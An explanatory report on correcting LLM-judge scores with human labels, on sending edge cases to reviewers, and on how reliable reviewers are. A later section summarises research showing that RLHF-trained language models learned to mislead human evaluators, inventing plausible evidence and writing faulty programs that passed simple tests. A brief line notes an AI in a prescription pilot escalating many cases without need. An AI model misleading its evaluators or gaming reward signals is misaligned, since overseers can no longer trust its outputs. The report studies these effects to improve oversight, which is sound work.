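Prediction-powered inference, which statisticians introduced in 2023, uses the same labels differently. It takes the judge's average over all outputs and adds the average gap between the human verdict and the judge's verdict in a labelled sample:

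estimate = judge's average on everything + average of (human − judge) in the sample

Suppose the judge accepts 95.1% of the month's answers, and people label a random sample of 400. In that sample, the judge rejected six good answers and accepted ten faulty ones. The average gap between the human labels and the judge's is (6 − 10)/400, or −1 point, so the estimate is 94.1% good answers and 5.9% faulty ones.

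The method gains precision when the judge disagrees with human reviewers less often than the assistant makes mistakes. Here the judge disagrees on 3.9% of answers and the assistant makes mistakes on 5%, so the difference between the judge's and the reviewers' mistake counts varies slightly less from sample to sample than the reviewers' count does. If the judge disagreed on 8% of answers, the method would be less precise than using the reviewers' count alone.

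A tuned version, called PPI++, avoids that loss:

estimate = human average in the sample + λ × (judge's average on everything − judge's average in the sample)

With λ at 1, this is the basic method, and with λ at 0, it uses the human labels alone. The best λ for the imaginary judge is about 0.59. When the judge has scored far more outputs than people have, the share of human labels that the tuned version saves equals the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's:

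ρ² = J² × θ(1−θ) / (p(1−p))

For the imaginary judge, ρ² is 0.34, so tuning saves about a third of the labels. Its full set of options looks like this:

| Method | Margin with 456 human labels | Labels needed for ±2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Human verdicts only | ±2.0 points | 456 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±2.8 points | 874 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.8 points | 375 |
| Tuned version (PPI++) | ±1.6 points | 300 |
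| Best split between rejected and accepted answers | ±1.5 points | 247 |

The ranking in the middle rows holds generally. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples when the labelled outputs are a random subset of those being estimated. It also shows that with yes-or-no verdicts, no well-behaved method can beat the tuned version under those conditions. The method in the last row does better only because it drops the random-sampling condition, and it uses the judge before reviewers read the outputs instead of afterwards.

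Rogan–Gladen works better when the labels come from somewhere else, such as an earlier month. Suppose the assistant's fault rate doubles from 5% to 10%, and the team has only last month's labels. The judge now accepts 92.2% of answers. Rogan–Gladen gives (0.922 + 0.6 − 1)/0.58, or 90% good, which is correct. Prediction-powered inference adds last month's average gap of −0.1 points and gets 92.1%, so it misses about two-fifths of the increase in faults.

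A calibration set with extra faults causes a worse problem. If half the labelled answers were faulty, the average gap would be −19 points, and the unweighted method would estimate that 24% of the month's answers were faulty. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, prediction-powered inference was biased whenever the share of good outputs in the calibration set differed from the share in the test set, while Rogan–Gladen was not. The comparison assumes the judge's two error rates stay the same. If this month's faults are subtler than last month's, Rogan–Gladen is biased too.

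All of these methods correct the automated judge's scores towards the reviewers' verdicts, so if reviewers recognise only half the faults, the corrected figure will have the same error.

### When there are very few labels

With only a few dozen labels, the estimates of the judge's error rates can be implausible and distort the correction. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the system's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, while restricting each of the judge's rates to a plausible range. They use the labels to calculate the interval that contains each rate with 75% probability, so the range narrows as labels accumulate.

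On tests involving toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, this method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++. Applying it separately to outputs on which the judge was more and less confident brought the reduction to about 30% when labels were scarcest. The method introduces a small bias, which doesn't shrink with more data if the range is wrong. The analysis also shows that when 5% of outputs are faulty, a one-point error in the assumed false-alarm rate shifts the estimate 19 times as much as a one-point error in the assumed share of faults caught, because there are 19 good outputs for every faulty one.

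Arawjo, whose software applies prediction-powered corrections automatically, sets a minimum of 15 human labels. Arawjo's simulations also suggest that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and not worth using when it is below 0.2. The imaginary judge falls between these thresholds. The correction is still needed when agreement is high. In simulated comparisons between systems using raw judge scores, the risk of reporting a difference that did not exist was, for many numerical measures of agreement, highest when humans and the judge agreed almost perfectly.

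### Why the saving usually stops at half

A team might hope that a better correction method would let a few dozen labels do the work of thousands. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this is impossible under conditions that are common when people evaluate the newest models. The conditions are:

- Each output gets a yes-or-no score from both the judge and the human.
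- The human labels come from a random sample.
- The estimate is unbiased and uses only the scores, not the content of the outputs.
- The judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated system is right.

Under these conditions ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the judge can save at most half the human labels, however many outputs it scores.

Suppose the support assistant gives 5,000 faulty answers and the judge also makes 5,000 mistakes. The judge is most useful if it rejects all 5,000 faulty answers along with 5,000 good ones. Reviewers can then trust the 90,000 answers it accepts, but half of the rejected answers are good, and only human review can establish that proportion. For this judge, ρ² is 0.47. The judge is less useful if some of its mistakes are faulty answers it accepts. If all of them are, it accepts every answer and saves no human review. Dorner and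 colleagues show that a judge may save no human review even when its agreement with human reviewers is arbitrarily close to perfect.

The last condition narrowly fails to apply to the imaginary judge, which agrees with people on 96.1% of answers, while the assistant is right on 95%. A more general version of the theorem covers such cases for prediction-powered inference. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the system, each human label can be worth at most 2/ε labels. Here ε is 0.78, so the limit is about 2.6, but the actual figure is only 1.5 because the judge misses 2,000 faults.

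Gains on real benchmarks are also mostly below a factor of two. Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible saving in labels on MT-Bench and the multiple-choice test MMLU. With yes-or-no scores, the saving exceeded half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and on MMLU it was often far smaller. In earlier studies they review, the gain was rarely equivalent to more than 50% extra labels. These experiments used models from 2024 and earlier, but the theorem depends on how the judge compares with the system, not on how good either one is, so the limit remains if both improve together.

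A team can get past the limit by breaking one of its conditions, and the last condition is the most promising one to break. Checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. For example, a judge with access to the payment record may verify a refund message almost perfectly, even if the assistant that wrote the message often gets refunds wrong. A judge trained specifically for the task, or one that reports a probability instead of a verdict, can also do somewhat better.

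### Letting the judge's doubt decide who gets labelled

Choosing which outputs people label makes the sample non-random. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) shows how best to divide a budget between an expensive rater, such as a person, and a cheap one, such as an LLM judge.

Their simpler rule labels every output with the same probability:

share to label = √( (cost of judge / cost of person) × E / (V − E) )

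Here V is the variance of the human scores, and E is the average squared error of the judge, which for yes-or-no verdicts is the rate of disagreement with people. When E is close to V or above it, people should label everything and the team should drop the judge. For the imaginary judge, V is 0.0475 and E is 0.039. If a human review costs a hundred times as much as a judge's verdict, people should label about 21% of the outputs that the judge scores, and the team needs about 90% of what human review alone would cost for the same precision. Making the judge more accurate saves far more than making it cheaper. If it disagreed with people on only 1% of answers, the share to label would fall to 5% and the cost to about 30%.

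The second rule sends people the outputs that the judge is most likely to get wrong. An output's chance of getting a human label is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error, up to a threshold above which people label every output. Below that threshold, an answer the judge has a 16% chance of getting wrong is twice as likely to get a human label as one with a 4% chance. Dividing each difference between the human and judge scores by the output's chance of getting a label keeps the estimate unbiased, as the weights do in the two-group example.

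Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rules on questions from Chatbot Arena by estimating how often the expensive rater would prefer GPT-4's answer to Claude 2.1's. To reach a typical error of five points, the second rule needed about 40% of the budget required when using the expensive rater alone. A support team should expect a smaller saving. The expensive rater was the majority vote of ten runs of Gemini 1.5 Flash rather than a person, and the cheap rater was a small model trained to predict that vote. The researchers had also set the rule's parameters in advance, using comparisons between other models.

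The gains were smaller when the parameters first had to be learned from 200 fully labelled examples. On a question-answering dataset with real human labels, the second rule did hardly better than the first. It relies on the judge's uncertainty estimates to predict when the judge is likely to be wrong, and those estimates were far from perfect. The fixed-rate rule is the safer starting point because it needs no such estimates and beat labelling everything in every experiment.

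### When the correction points the wrong way

Corrections are least reliable when a team compares two systems, such as the assistant before and after an update. The judge may miss one system's faults more often than the other's, so error rates measured once may not hold for both, even though the Rogan–Gladen correction treats those rates as properties of the judge alone.

Suppose the update leaves the support assistant's fault rate at 5% but makes the faults more fluent, so the judge rejects only 30% of them instead of 60%. The judge's acceptance rate rises from 95.1% to 96.6%. Correcting the new rate with the judge's old error rates gives an estimate of 97.6% good answers, so the team reports that the update has halved the fault rate, although it is still 5%.

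Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found errors of this kind on real data. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on two subjects from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with known answers, using Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B as judges. These are the results for Mistral Large, as Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points:

| | Biology | Mathematics |
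|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, the judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. The raw scores ranked the wrong model higher. Applying the shared correction to both models more than doubled the error and gave an interval entirely on the wrong side of zero. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed this false confidence, but the interval was more than a hundred points wide because the correction divides by J, which was near zero for Gemma. PPI++ got the direction right, but its interval narrowly excluded the true value.

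The mathematics result is more worrying for a careful team, because a check beforehand would not have prevented the mistake. The judge's J was 0.40 for one model and 0.52 for the other, and the interval for the difference included zero, so a team could reasonably have used the same error rates for both models. It would then have reported a clear win for Qwen when the two models were practically tied.

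When the judge is weak, J is close to zero, and Rogan–Gladen becomes unstable because it divides by J. PPI++ instead reduces λ and relies more on the human labels, so the team loses the savings but keeps a usable estimate. However, if the team reuses one set of labels for several systems, PPI++ becomes equivalent to Rogan–Gladen and has the same instability.

Fiedler therefore recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J separately for each system, with intervals, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between systems. A support team following this advice would label fresh answers after every update. In the staged release described earlier, reviewers read about 67 of the new model's answers a day. At a 5% fault rate, about three of those would be faulty, so reviewers would need nine days to collect even 30 faulty answers for measuring the judge's specificity.

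## Why send every edge case to a person?

An hour spent reading edge cases usually finds far more faults than an hour spent on other outputs. An edge case is an output that is unusual, uncertain, high in stakes or scored inconsistently by the automated checks. Suppose that 2,000 of the support assistant's 100,000 monthly answers are edge cases, and that 20% of them are faulty, compared with 1% of the other 98,000. (This assistant is better than the one in earlier examples, which got 5% of its answers wrong.) The month contains 1,380 faults, 400 of them in edge cases and 980 elsewhere. Reviewers with time for 5,000 answers could use it in two ways:

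| How reviewers use 5,000 reads | Faults found | Reads per fault |
|---|---|---|
| All drawn at random | 69 | 72 |
| All 2,000 edge cases and 3,000 random others | 430 | 12 |

Nearly all the gain comes from the 2,000 edge cases, where one answer in five is faulty. Reviewers find only 30 faults in the other 3,000 reads. If reviewers recognise only half the faults they read, both totals halve and the ratio between them stays the same.

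Nothing flagged the 980 faults outside the edge cases, and these make up 71% of the total. A team that reviewed only edge cases would miss all 980, even if it reviewed every edge case perfectly.

### Five signals and what they miss

The most familiar signal is low confidence. Scoring software estimates how likely each verdict is to be right, and people read the cases with the lowest estimates. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on the state's reading and writing tests, explains that the Texas scoring engine's estimate comes from a separate statistical model, which predicts whether the engine's score will match the final human score. That model is fitted to responses that people have also scored.

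Selecting cases for review by low confidence misses the errors an LLM judge makes with high confidence. If the shop shortened its return period yesterday and the judge still has the old policy, it will confidently pass an outdated answer. A language model's stated confidence can also be nearly useless. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo to judge pairs of chatbot answers and state its confidence in each verdict. A verdict that matched people's preference had only about a 55% chance of getting a higher confidence score than one that didn't, compared with 50% if the scores were random.

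Unfamiliar input is a question unlike those the system was built and tested on, such as one about a new product. The Texas engine flags responses made up largely of words that its training responses did not contain. A check like that misses new kinds of input that use familiar words. Verges's *AI-Assisted Responses to Statewide Assessment Writing Prompts* describes an unusual pattern that Florida's scorers noticed in some test essays, starting in spring 2024. An essay written with a chatbot's help mostly uses common words, so a vocabulary check would probably not flag it.

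High stakes are a reason to review an answer even when it is probably right. A support team might have a person check every refund above $500. In Florida, separate software scans everything students write for phrases that suggest harm to themselves or others, and people review what it finds, according to the Florida Department of Education's *Scoring of B.E.S.T. Writing in 2023–2024 and Beyond* (2023). But rules about stakes miss harms that nobody foresaw, as when a question about a late parcel looks routine but the parcel contains insulin.

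Automated checks can also conflict, as when a rule check passes an answer and the LLM judge rejects it. Texas scores each essay with two models and sends it to an expert if the two scores differ by more than a point, or if the essay is very short but scores above the minimum. In spring 2024, the final version of the scoring engine flagged about 29,700 essays for one of these reasons, and experts gave them scores ranging from zero to full marks.

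In *ACT as Human*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) had one language model label images and text, and another estimate the chance that each label was wrong. A different model was usually better at finding errors than the labelling model was at finding its own, though often not by much. Comparing two checks won't reveal a mistake that both make, and they are likely to make the same mistake if they rely on the same outdated policy page.

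The remaining signal comes from users who complain or ask for a person. In Texas, parents and school districts can ask for a test to be rescored by hand. The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that they asked for this on about 21,600 of more than 3 million reading tests, and 28% of the rescored tests got a different score. Rescoring can only raise a score, so nobody has a reason to report one that is too high. An appeal costs $50 if the score stays the same, and a principal whose students mostly come from low-income families doubted that parents there would risk the fee.

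The 28% is also weaker evidence of faulty scoring than it looks. In a random sample from 2024, the engine and people gave different scores for ideas on about 46% of essays. If the human score is higher in half of such cases, rereading randomly chosen essays would raise about 23% of their ideas scores. The third-grade results are stronger evidence, because Dallas sent in about 450 tests and 85% came back with higher scores.

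### When a flag is not worth reading

Whether to read a particular edge case depends on a simple comparison. Reading it is worthwhile when

chance of a fault × harm averted by catching it > cost of reading

If a reviewer costs $30 an hour and takes two minutes per answer, each review costs $1. If 20% of edge cases have a fault, reviewing them is worth the cost when catching a fault prevents more than $5 of harm. For other answers, with a fault rate of 1%, that threshold rises to $100.

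Suppose the 2,000 edge cases divide up as follows, with each answer counted once:

| Signal | Answers | Share faulty | Harm averted per fault caught | Average gain per read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 800 | 20% | $10 | $2.00 |
| Unfamiliar input | 400 | 26% | $2 | $0.52 |
| High stakes | 300 | 2% | $500 | $10.00 |
| Conflicting checks | 200 | 35% | $10 | $3.50 |
| Complaint or request | 300 | 20% | $20 | $4.00 |

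Reviewing every edge case is well worth the cost overall, with an average gain of $3.35 per read. Full review isn't worth the cost for responses to unfamiliar input, even though that group has the second-highest fault rate, because most of its faults are trivial, such as a stilted reply to a joke. The high-stakes group has the lowest fault rate but the best return.

Only harm that a reviewer can still prevent counts, and there may be none left to prevent once a wrong $500 refund has been paid. Reviewers also have to recognise the fault to prevent the harm. If they recognise only half the faults, every figure in the last column halves, and reading the low-confidence answers only breaks even.

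One group of flagged responses in Texas probably fails the rule. In spring 2024 the final engine flagged about 65,000 responses for unfamiliar vocabulary and sent them to expert readers. On every question, the experts gave at least 97% of these responses a zero. The Texas Education Agency found that the experts' scores agreed very closely with the engine's and suggested that people might no longer need to read such responses.

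Dallas faced the same calculation when deciding which scores to appeal. It sent in 5,420 tests, and 35% came back with higher scores. At $50 for each unchanged score, the bill would be about $176,000, or $93 per score raised. For third grade, where 85% of scores went up, the cost would be about $9 per score raised.

### Letting the judge abstain

Sending low-confidence verdicts to people is a form of selective prediction, in which a model gives a verdict only when its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains. Raising the threshold usually lowers the model's error rate on the cases it handles alone, called selective risk, but also lowers the share of cases it handles alone, called coverage.

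To set the threshold, a team needs a random sample that people have labelled. Suppose the support team has 500 labelled answers and wants the judge to disagree with people on at most 5% of the answers it handles alone. The team starts with a very strict threshold and loosens it step by step:

| Lowest confidence accepted | Answers the judge handles | Disagreements with people | Observed rate | Upper limit on the true rate (90% confidence) |
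|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 150 | 2 | 1.3% | 3.5% |
| 0.95 | 250 | 6 | 2.4% | 4.2% |
| 0.90 | 320 | 10 | 3.1% | 4.8% |
| 0.80 | 400 | 16 | 4.0% | 5.6% |

At 0.80 the observed rate looks acceptable, but the upper limit is above 5%, so the team keeps 0.90 as the threshold. Testing thresholds in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure lets the team try many of them without weakening the guarantee. The judge then handles 64% of answers, and people review the other 36%, which for this assistant is 36,000 answers and 1,200 hours a month.

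Jung and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 90% (or another level that the user chooses), this procedure's verdicts above the threshold will agree with people at least as often as the target requires. They tested it on judging which of two texts people prefer. The models' own probabilities were overconfident, so the researchers measured confidence by prompting the judge five times, each time with a different set of five human-labelled examples, and averaging the results. Confidence is low when these "simulated annotators" disagree.

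They also arranged three judges in a cascade. Mistral 7B, a small and cheap model, judges first. If its confidence is too low, the case passes to GPT-3.5 and then to GPT-4, and if GPT-4's confidence is also too low, the system abstains. With 500 labelled pairs from Chatbot Arena and a target of 85% agreement, the results over 1,000 random splits of the data were:

| Method | Share of pairs judged | Splits that met the target |
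|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, keeping verdicts with confidence of at least 0.85 | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, threshold set by the observed rate | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Cascade, threshold set by the upper limit | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Relying on the observed rate fails nearly half the time, because the sample is about as likely to overstate the judge's performance as to understate it. The cascade covers slightly more pairs and meets its target as often as the theory predicts. On summaries of online posts, with a 90% target, it covered 55.7% of pairs and met the target in 90.8% of splits. The judges are old models, but the proof doesn't depend on which model is the judge, and a better one would mainly raise coverage.

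The guarantee assumes the labelled data come from the same source as the live data. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by setting the threshold on answers from some chatbots and applying it to answers from others. The target still held more than 90% of the time. A new returns policy would be a more serious violation. The guarantee also covers only the average over all the cases the judge handles, so it can hold even if the judge does badly on Portuguese answers.

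For a support team, the more serious problem is that the guarantee only covers agreement. Only 1.4% of answers are faulty, so a judge that accepts everything would meet a 95% target without ever abstaining. The team should instead apply the procedure to the answers the judge accepts and limit the share of those that are faulty. This takes more labels, because to show with 90% confidence that at most 0.5% of accepted answers are faulty, reviewers need at least 460 labelled answers above the threshold with no faults among them.

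### Essays that the computer was unsure about

Several US states send test essays to people when the scoring software has low confidence. GovTech's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests* reports that people in New Jersey review responses the software marks as "unusual" or "borderline". The contractor, Cambium, assumed in its proposal for the 2026 tests that 25% of responses would go to people. The year before, under an earlier version of the tests, software alone scored about 90% of essays.

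New Hampshire usually sent 15% to 25% of essays to people, according to *NH is pausing its use of AI to grade standardized test essays* (Gibson, 2024). Florida sends low-confidence and unusual essays to people, along with some chosen only for monitoring. The Florida Department of Education's *2025–26 B.E.S.T. Writing Assessments Fact Sheet* (2025) states that the automated engine scores most essays. Cambium supplies the scoring in these states and in Texas, so their similar rates are not independent evidence about the right share to send to people.

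Texas has published the most detail. In spring 2024 people scored 28.2% of its 9.7 million written responses, for these reasons:

| Reason for human scoring | Responses | Share of all responses |
|---|---|---|
| Random check | 926,506 | 9.6% |
| Unusual response or score | 222,471 | 2.3% |
| Low confidence | 1,588,547 | 16.4% |

Even at that rate, Texas hired almost 10,000 fewer scorers than in 2023 and saved about $9.8 million, according to The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade*.

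Because people also scored a random sample, the report can show whether low confidence picked out the badly scored responses. On short answers, exact agreement was:

| | Engine and final human score | Two human readers |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 87.1% | 84.8% |
| Low-confidence responses | 72.5% | 78.9% |

The engine's mismatch rate was about twice as high on low-confidence answers (27.5% compared with 12.9%). People also disagreed with each other more often on these answers, so some were hard to score. But the engine's agreement went from slightly better than a second reader's to clearly worse, which suggests that the low-confidence flag also picked up weaknesses in the engine. About 10% of essays in the random sample had a gap of two or more points on the six-point scale for ideas, compared with 18% of low-confidence essays.

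Most low-confidence scores were still right. If the random sample represents all short answers, roughly three in five mismatches were among answers on which the engine was confident. That share is close to the 71% of faults that had no flag in the example of the imaginary support assistant, although many of the Texas mismatches may be differences of opinion rather than errors.

Texas flags the least confident tenth of responses to each question, however well the engine handles that question. On a grade 9 sentence-rewriting task, human readers changed 4.9% of the engine's 75,321 low-confidence scores, compared with 44% on a grade 7 reading question. Moving readers from the first question to the second would have corrected many more scores. A threshold based on the expected error rate, rather than a fixed percentile, would make that shift automatically.

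The Texas Education Agency has committed to sending at least 25% of responses to people. According to its technical report, the agency might raise the confidence threshold or enlarge the random sample if a planned change would otherwise send people too few responses.

### Keeping a random sample alongside the flags

Like any targeted sample, edge cases alone give a false picture of overall quality. Here, 20% of them are faulty, compared with 1.4% of all answers. Changes in their fault rate over time are also misleading. If the team loosens its flagging criteria and this adds 2,000 answers, of which 5% are faulty, the fault rate among edge cases drops from 20% to 12.5%, although the assistant hasn't improved.

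The 3,000 random reads from the unflagged answers correct this. Once the team weights the results, the overall estimate is 1.4% with a margin of about ±0.35 points, compared with ±0.32 if all 5,000 reads had been random. The estimate is only slightly less precise, and the team finds six times as many faults.

The random reads are also the only planned way to find confident errors that no customer reports. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Human-in-the-loop quality sampling*, an unsigned engineering page, the grocery company Instacart has people check low-confidence results among the product details its models extract, and separately takes periodic samples to detect drops in quality. For the support assistant, each of the 30 unflagged faults may point to a missing flag. If four of them quote the old return period, the team can add a flag for that phrase.

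The system can also flag more cases than reviewers have time to read. Texas set its threshold to flag the tenth of responses with the lowest confidence, but it retrained the engine partway through and had people read whatever either version flagged. That raised the share to 16.4%, and to 24.3% on one essay question. A cautious AI can cause the same problem. In Utah's prescription pilot, the AI escalated 28% of cases, and physicians thought nearly a third of those escalations were unnecessary. If a product launch tripled the support assistant's edge cases to 6,000, reviewers with time for 5,000 reads would leave 1,000 flagged answers unread and have no time for the random sample.

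The team should therefore set aside the random sample first, as Texas does, and spend the remaining review time on flagged cases. Lin and colleagues describe a budget rule that ranks cases by their estimated chance of error, so that people read from the top until their time runs out. For customer support, a better ranking would multiply the chance of error by the harm that review would prevent, so that a doubtful $500 refund comes before a clumsy greeting. Flagged answers at the bottom of the list should still have some chance of being selected, because otherwise nobody will notice if the ranking is wrong.

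## How reliable are the reviewers?

Trained reviewers often miss about a third or more of the faults. Radiologists in a breast-screening clinic missed 30% of the cancers that researchers added to their normal work, and physicians checking AI-drafted messages missed two-thirds of the faulty ones. Routine smear rescreening had a 73% miss rate.

Suppose the support assistant gets 5% of its answers wrong and reviewers miss 30% of the faulty answers they read. In a random sample of 456 answers, about 23 are faulty. The reviewers find 16 and report an error rate of 3.5%. The margin of error is ±1.7 points, so the interval barely includes the true rate. If they read 1,825 answers instead, the interval narrows to between 2.7% and 4.3% and no longer includes 5%.

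False alarms push the estimate the other way. If p is the true error rate, m the share of faults that reviewers miss and f the share of good answers that they wrongly reject, then

observed error rate = p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f

With m at 30% and f at 1%, the observed rate is 4.45%. This is close to the true rate, even though about one in five answers that reviewers called faulty was fine.

### Rare faults

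In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues gave people an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of images did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes two likely reasons. People who seldom find a target may give up each search sooner, and they may want stronger evidence before they report one.

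Some of these laboratory misses may come from habit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who keep answering "absent" can start to give that answer too quickly. Professionals with a patient's health at stake might be more careful, so Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested them at work. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of an urban hospital, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases were positive. According to *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, the clinic's readers missed 30% of the cancers, while the radiologists in the later session missed 12% of the same ones. The images were the same, so their difficulty can't explain the gap.

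The rarity of a fault also affects how reliably reviewers catch it. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A support reviewer who spends two minutes on each answer reads 240 in an eight-hour day. At a 5% error rate, about 12 of those will be faulty, but a false refund message that affects one answer in 1,000 will turn up only about once every four days.

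The same effect appears when people label data for AI systems. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones, even though they knew the proportion in advance. All these tasks involve images, so the effect on people reading text could be larger or smaller.

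### Seeing the machine's verdict first

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

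A newer study used a real language model. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that retrieves and cites medical sources. They judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

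In 48 cases, the physician started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Physicians who saw no support in the citations kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one citation supported CORA kept theirs in only 8 of the other 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good or bad citations at random, so some physicians may have judged a citation supportive because CORA had already persuaded them.

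Physicians can also miss errors even when they are fairly common. In a study by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians checked 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. On average they missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts, and only one physician addressed the errors in all four (PcMED Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). Yet 90% called the drafts trustworthy. They missed omissions about as often as false statements (*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, 2026). The study can't show how many of these errors the physicians would have made if they had written the replies themselves.

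When a support team's reviewers defer to the judge, their review also becomes a less reliable check on it. The imaginary judge described earlier accepts 2,000 of the month's 5,000 faulty answers. Suppose reviewers can see its verdicts and, because of them, accept half of those 2,000. They will then count 4,000 faulty answers, of which the judge rejected 3,000. Its specificity will appear to be 75% when it is really 60%, and the assistant's error rate will appear to be 4% when it is really 5%.

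### Answers that persuade

Reviewers also judge how convincing an answer sounds, and training can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that get high scores from a second model, which has learned to imitate human ratings. If people tend to approve of confident, well-argued mistakes, RLHF rewards those mistakes too.

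In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with 35 evaluators hired online and ten engineering and computer science students. The hired evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. To help them, they were shown a model's answer and its argument. The students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and none of them knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

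The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people accepted wrong outputs much more often:

| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, scored by a model of people's verdicts on such arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, scored by a model of general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, scored by whether they passed two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

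The evaluators made an effort in both conditions. They used the full three minutes on the questions before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. The trained models invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models misled people far less often, so the imperfect reward seems to be the cause.

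The time limit probably made the effect larger. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read, so evaluators had to rely partly on the model's argument. The models were also small and are now far behind the best ones. But support reviewers often work under similar time pressure, and a team that tunes its assistant on its own reviewers' approvals recreates the experiment. If reviewers went from accepting 41% of the assistant's errors to accepting 65%, the observed error rate would fall from about 3% to 1.7%, and the team would report cutting errors by two-fifths even though the true rate had stayed at 5%.

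Later work suggests that the problem extends beyond weak models and hurried readers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging with help from an AI that is usually but not always right, and concludes that it is hard to give such judges useful assistance. The dermatology study shows why. Its counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of cases, so a physician who copied it every time would have done better than the assisted physicians, who were right in 82.6%. Deferring to a more accurate system is a sensible way to get answers, but a reviewer who always defers will miss the 12.5% of cases the system gets wrong, which are the ones the review is meant to find.

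### Expertise and time

The clearest evidence that untrained graders can be unreliable comes from machine translation. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark errors in translations from a 2020 competition, with the whole document in view. The professionals ranked the systems very differently from the crowd workers who had graded the competition, and they clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Some automated metrics also did better than the crowd workers. The professionals also had a better method and more context, so expertise may not explain the whole difference.

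*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) summarises earlier research by Castilho and colleagues, which covered 11 languages and found that crowd workers scored machine translations higher than professionals did and edited them very little. The researchers suggest that untrained people don't notice the subtle differences that make one translation more suitable than another.

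Training also seems to protect people from automation bias. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a randomised simulation with 20 radiology residents at two levels of training, the more advanced group had about one-eleventh the odds of automation bias. With so few residents, the true effect could be much smaller. Experience didn't fully protect the radiologists in Dratsch's study, where the most experienced still got more than half the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

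Time pressure may affect how far off people's judgments are more than how often they defer to an AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI's estimate. Across 560 assessments, they switched from right to wrong 38 times and from wrong to right 29 times. The rate of switches from right to wrong was about 7% with or without time pressure, but the experts' estimates were further from the truth when they had to hurry.

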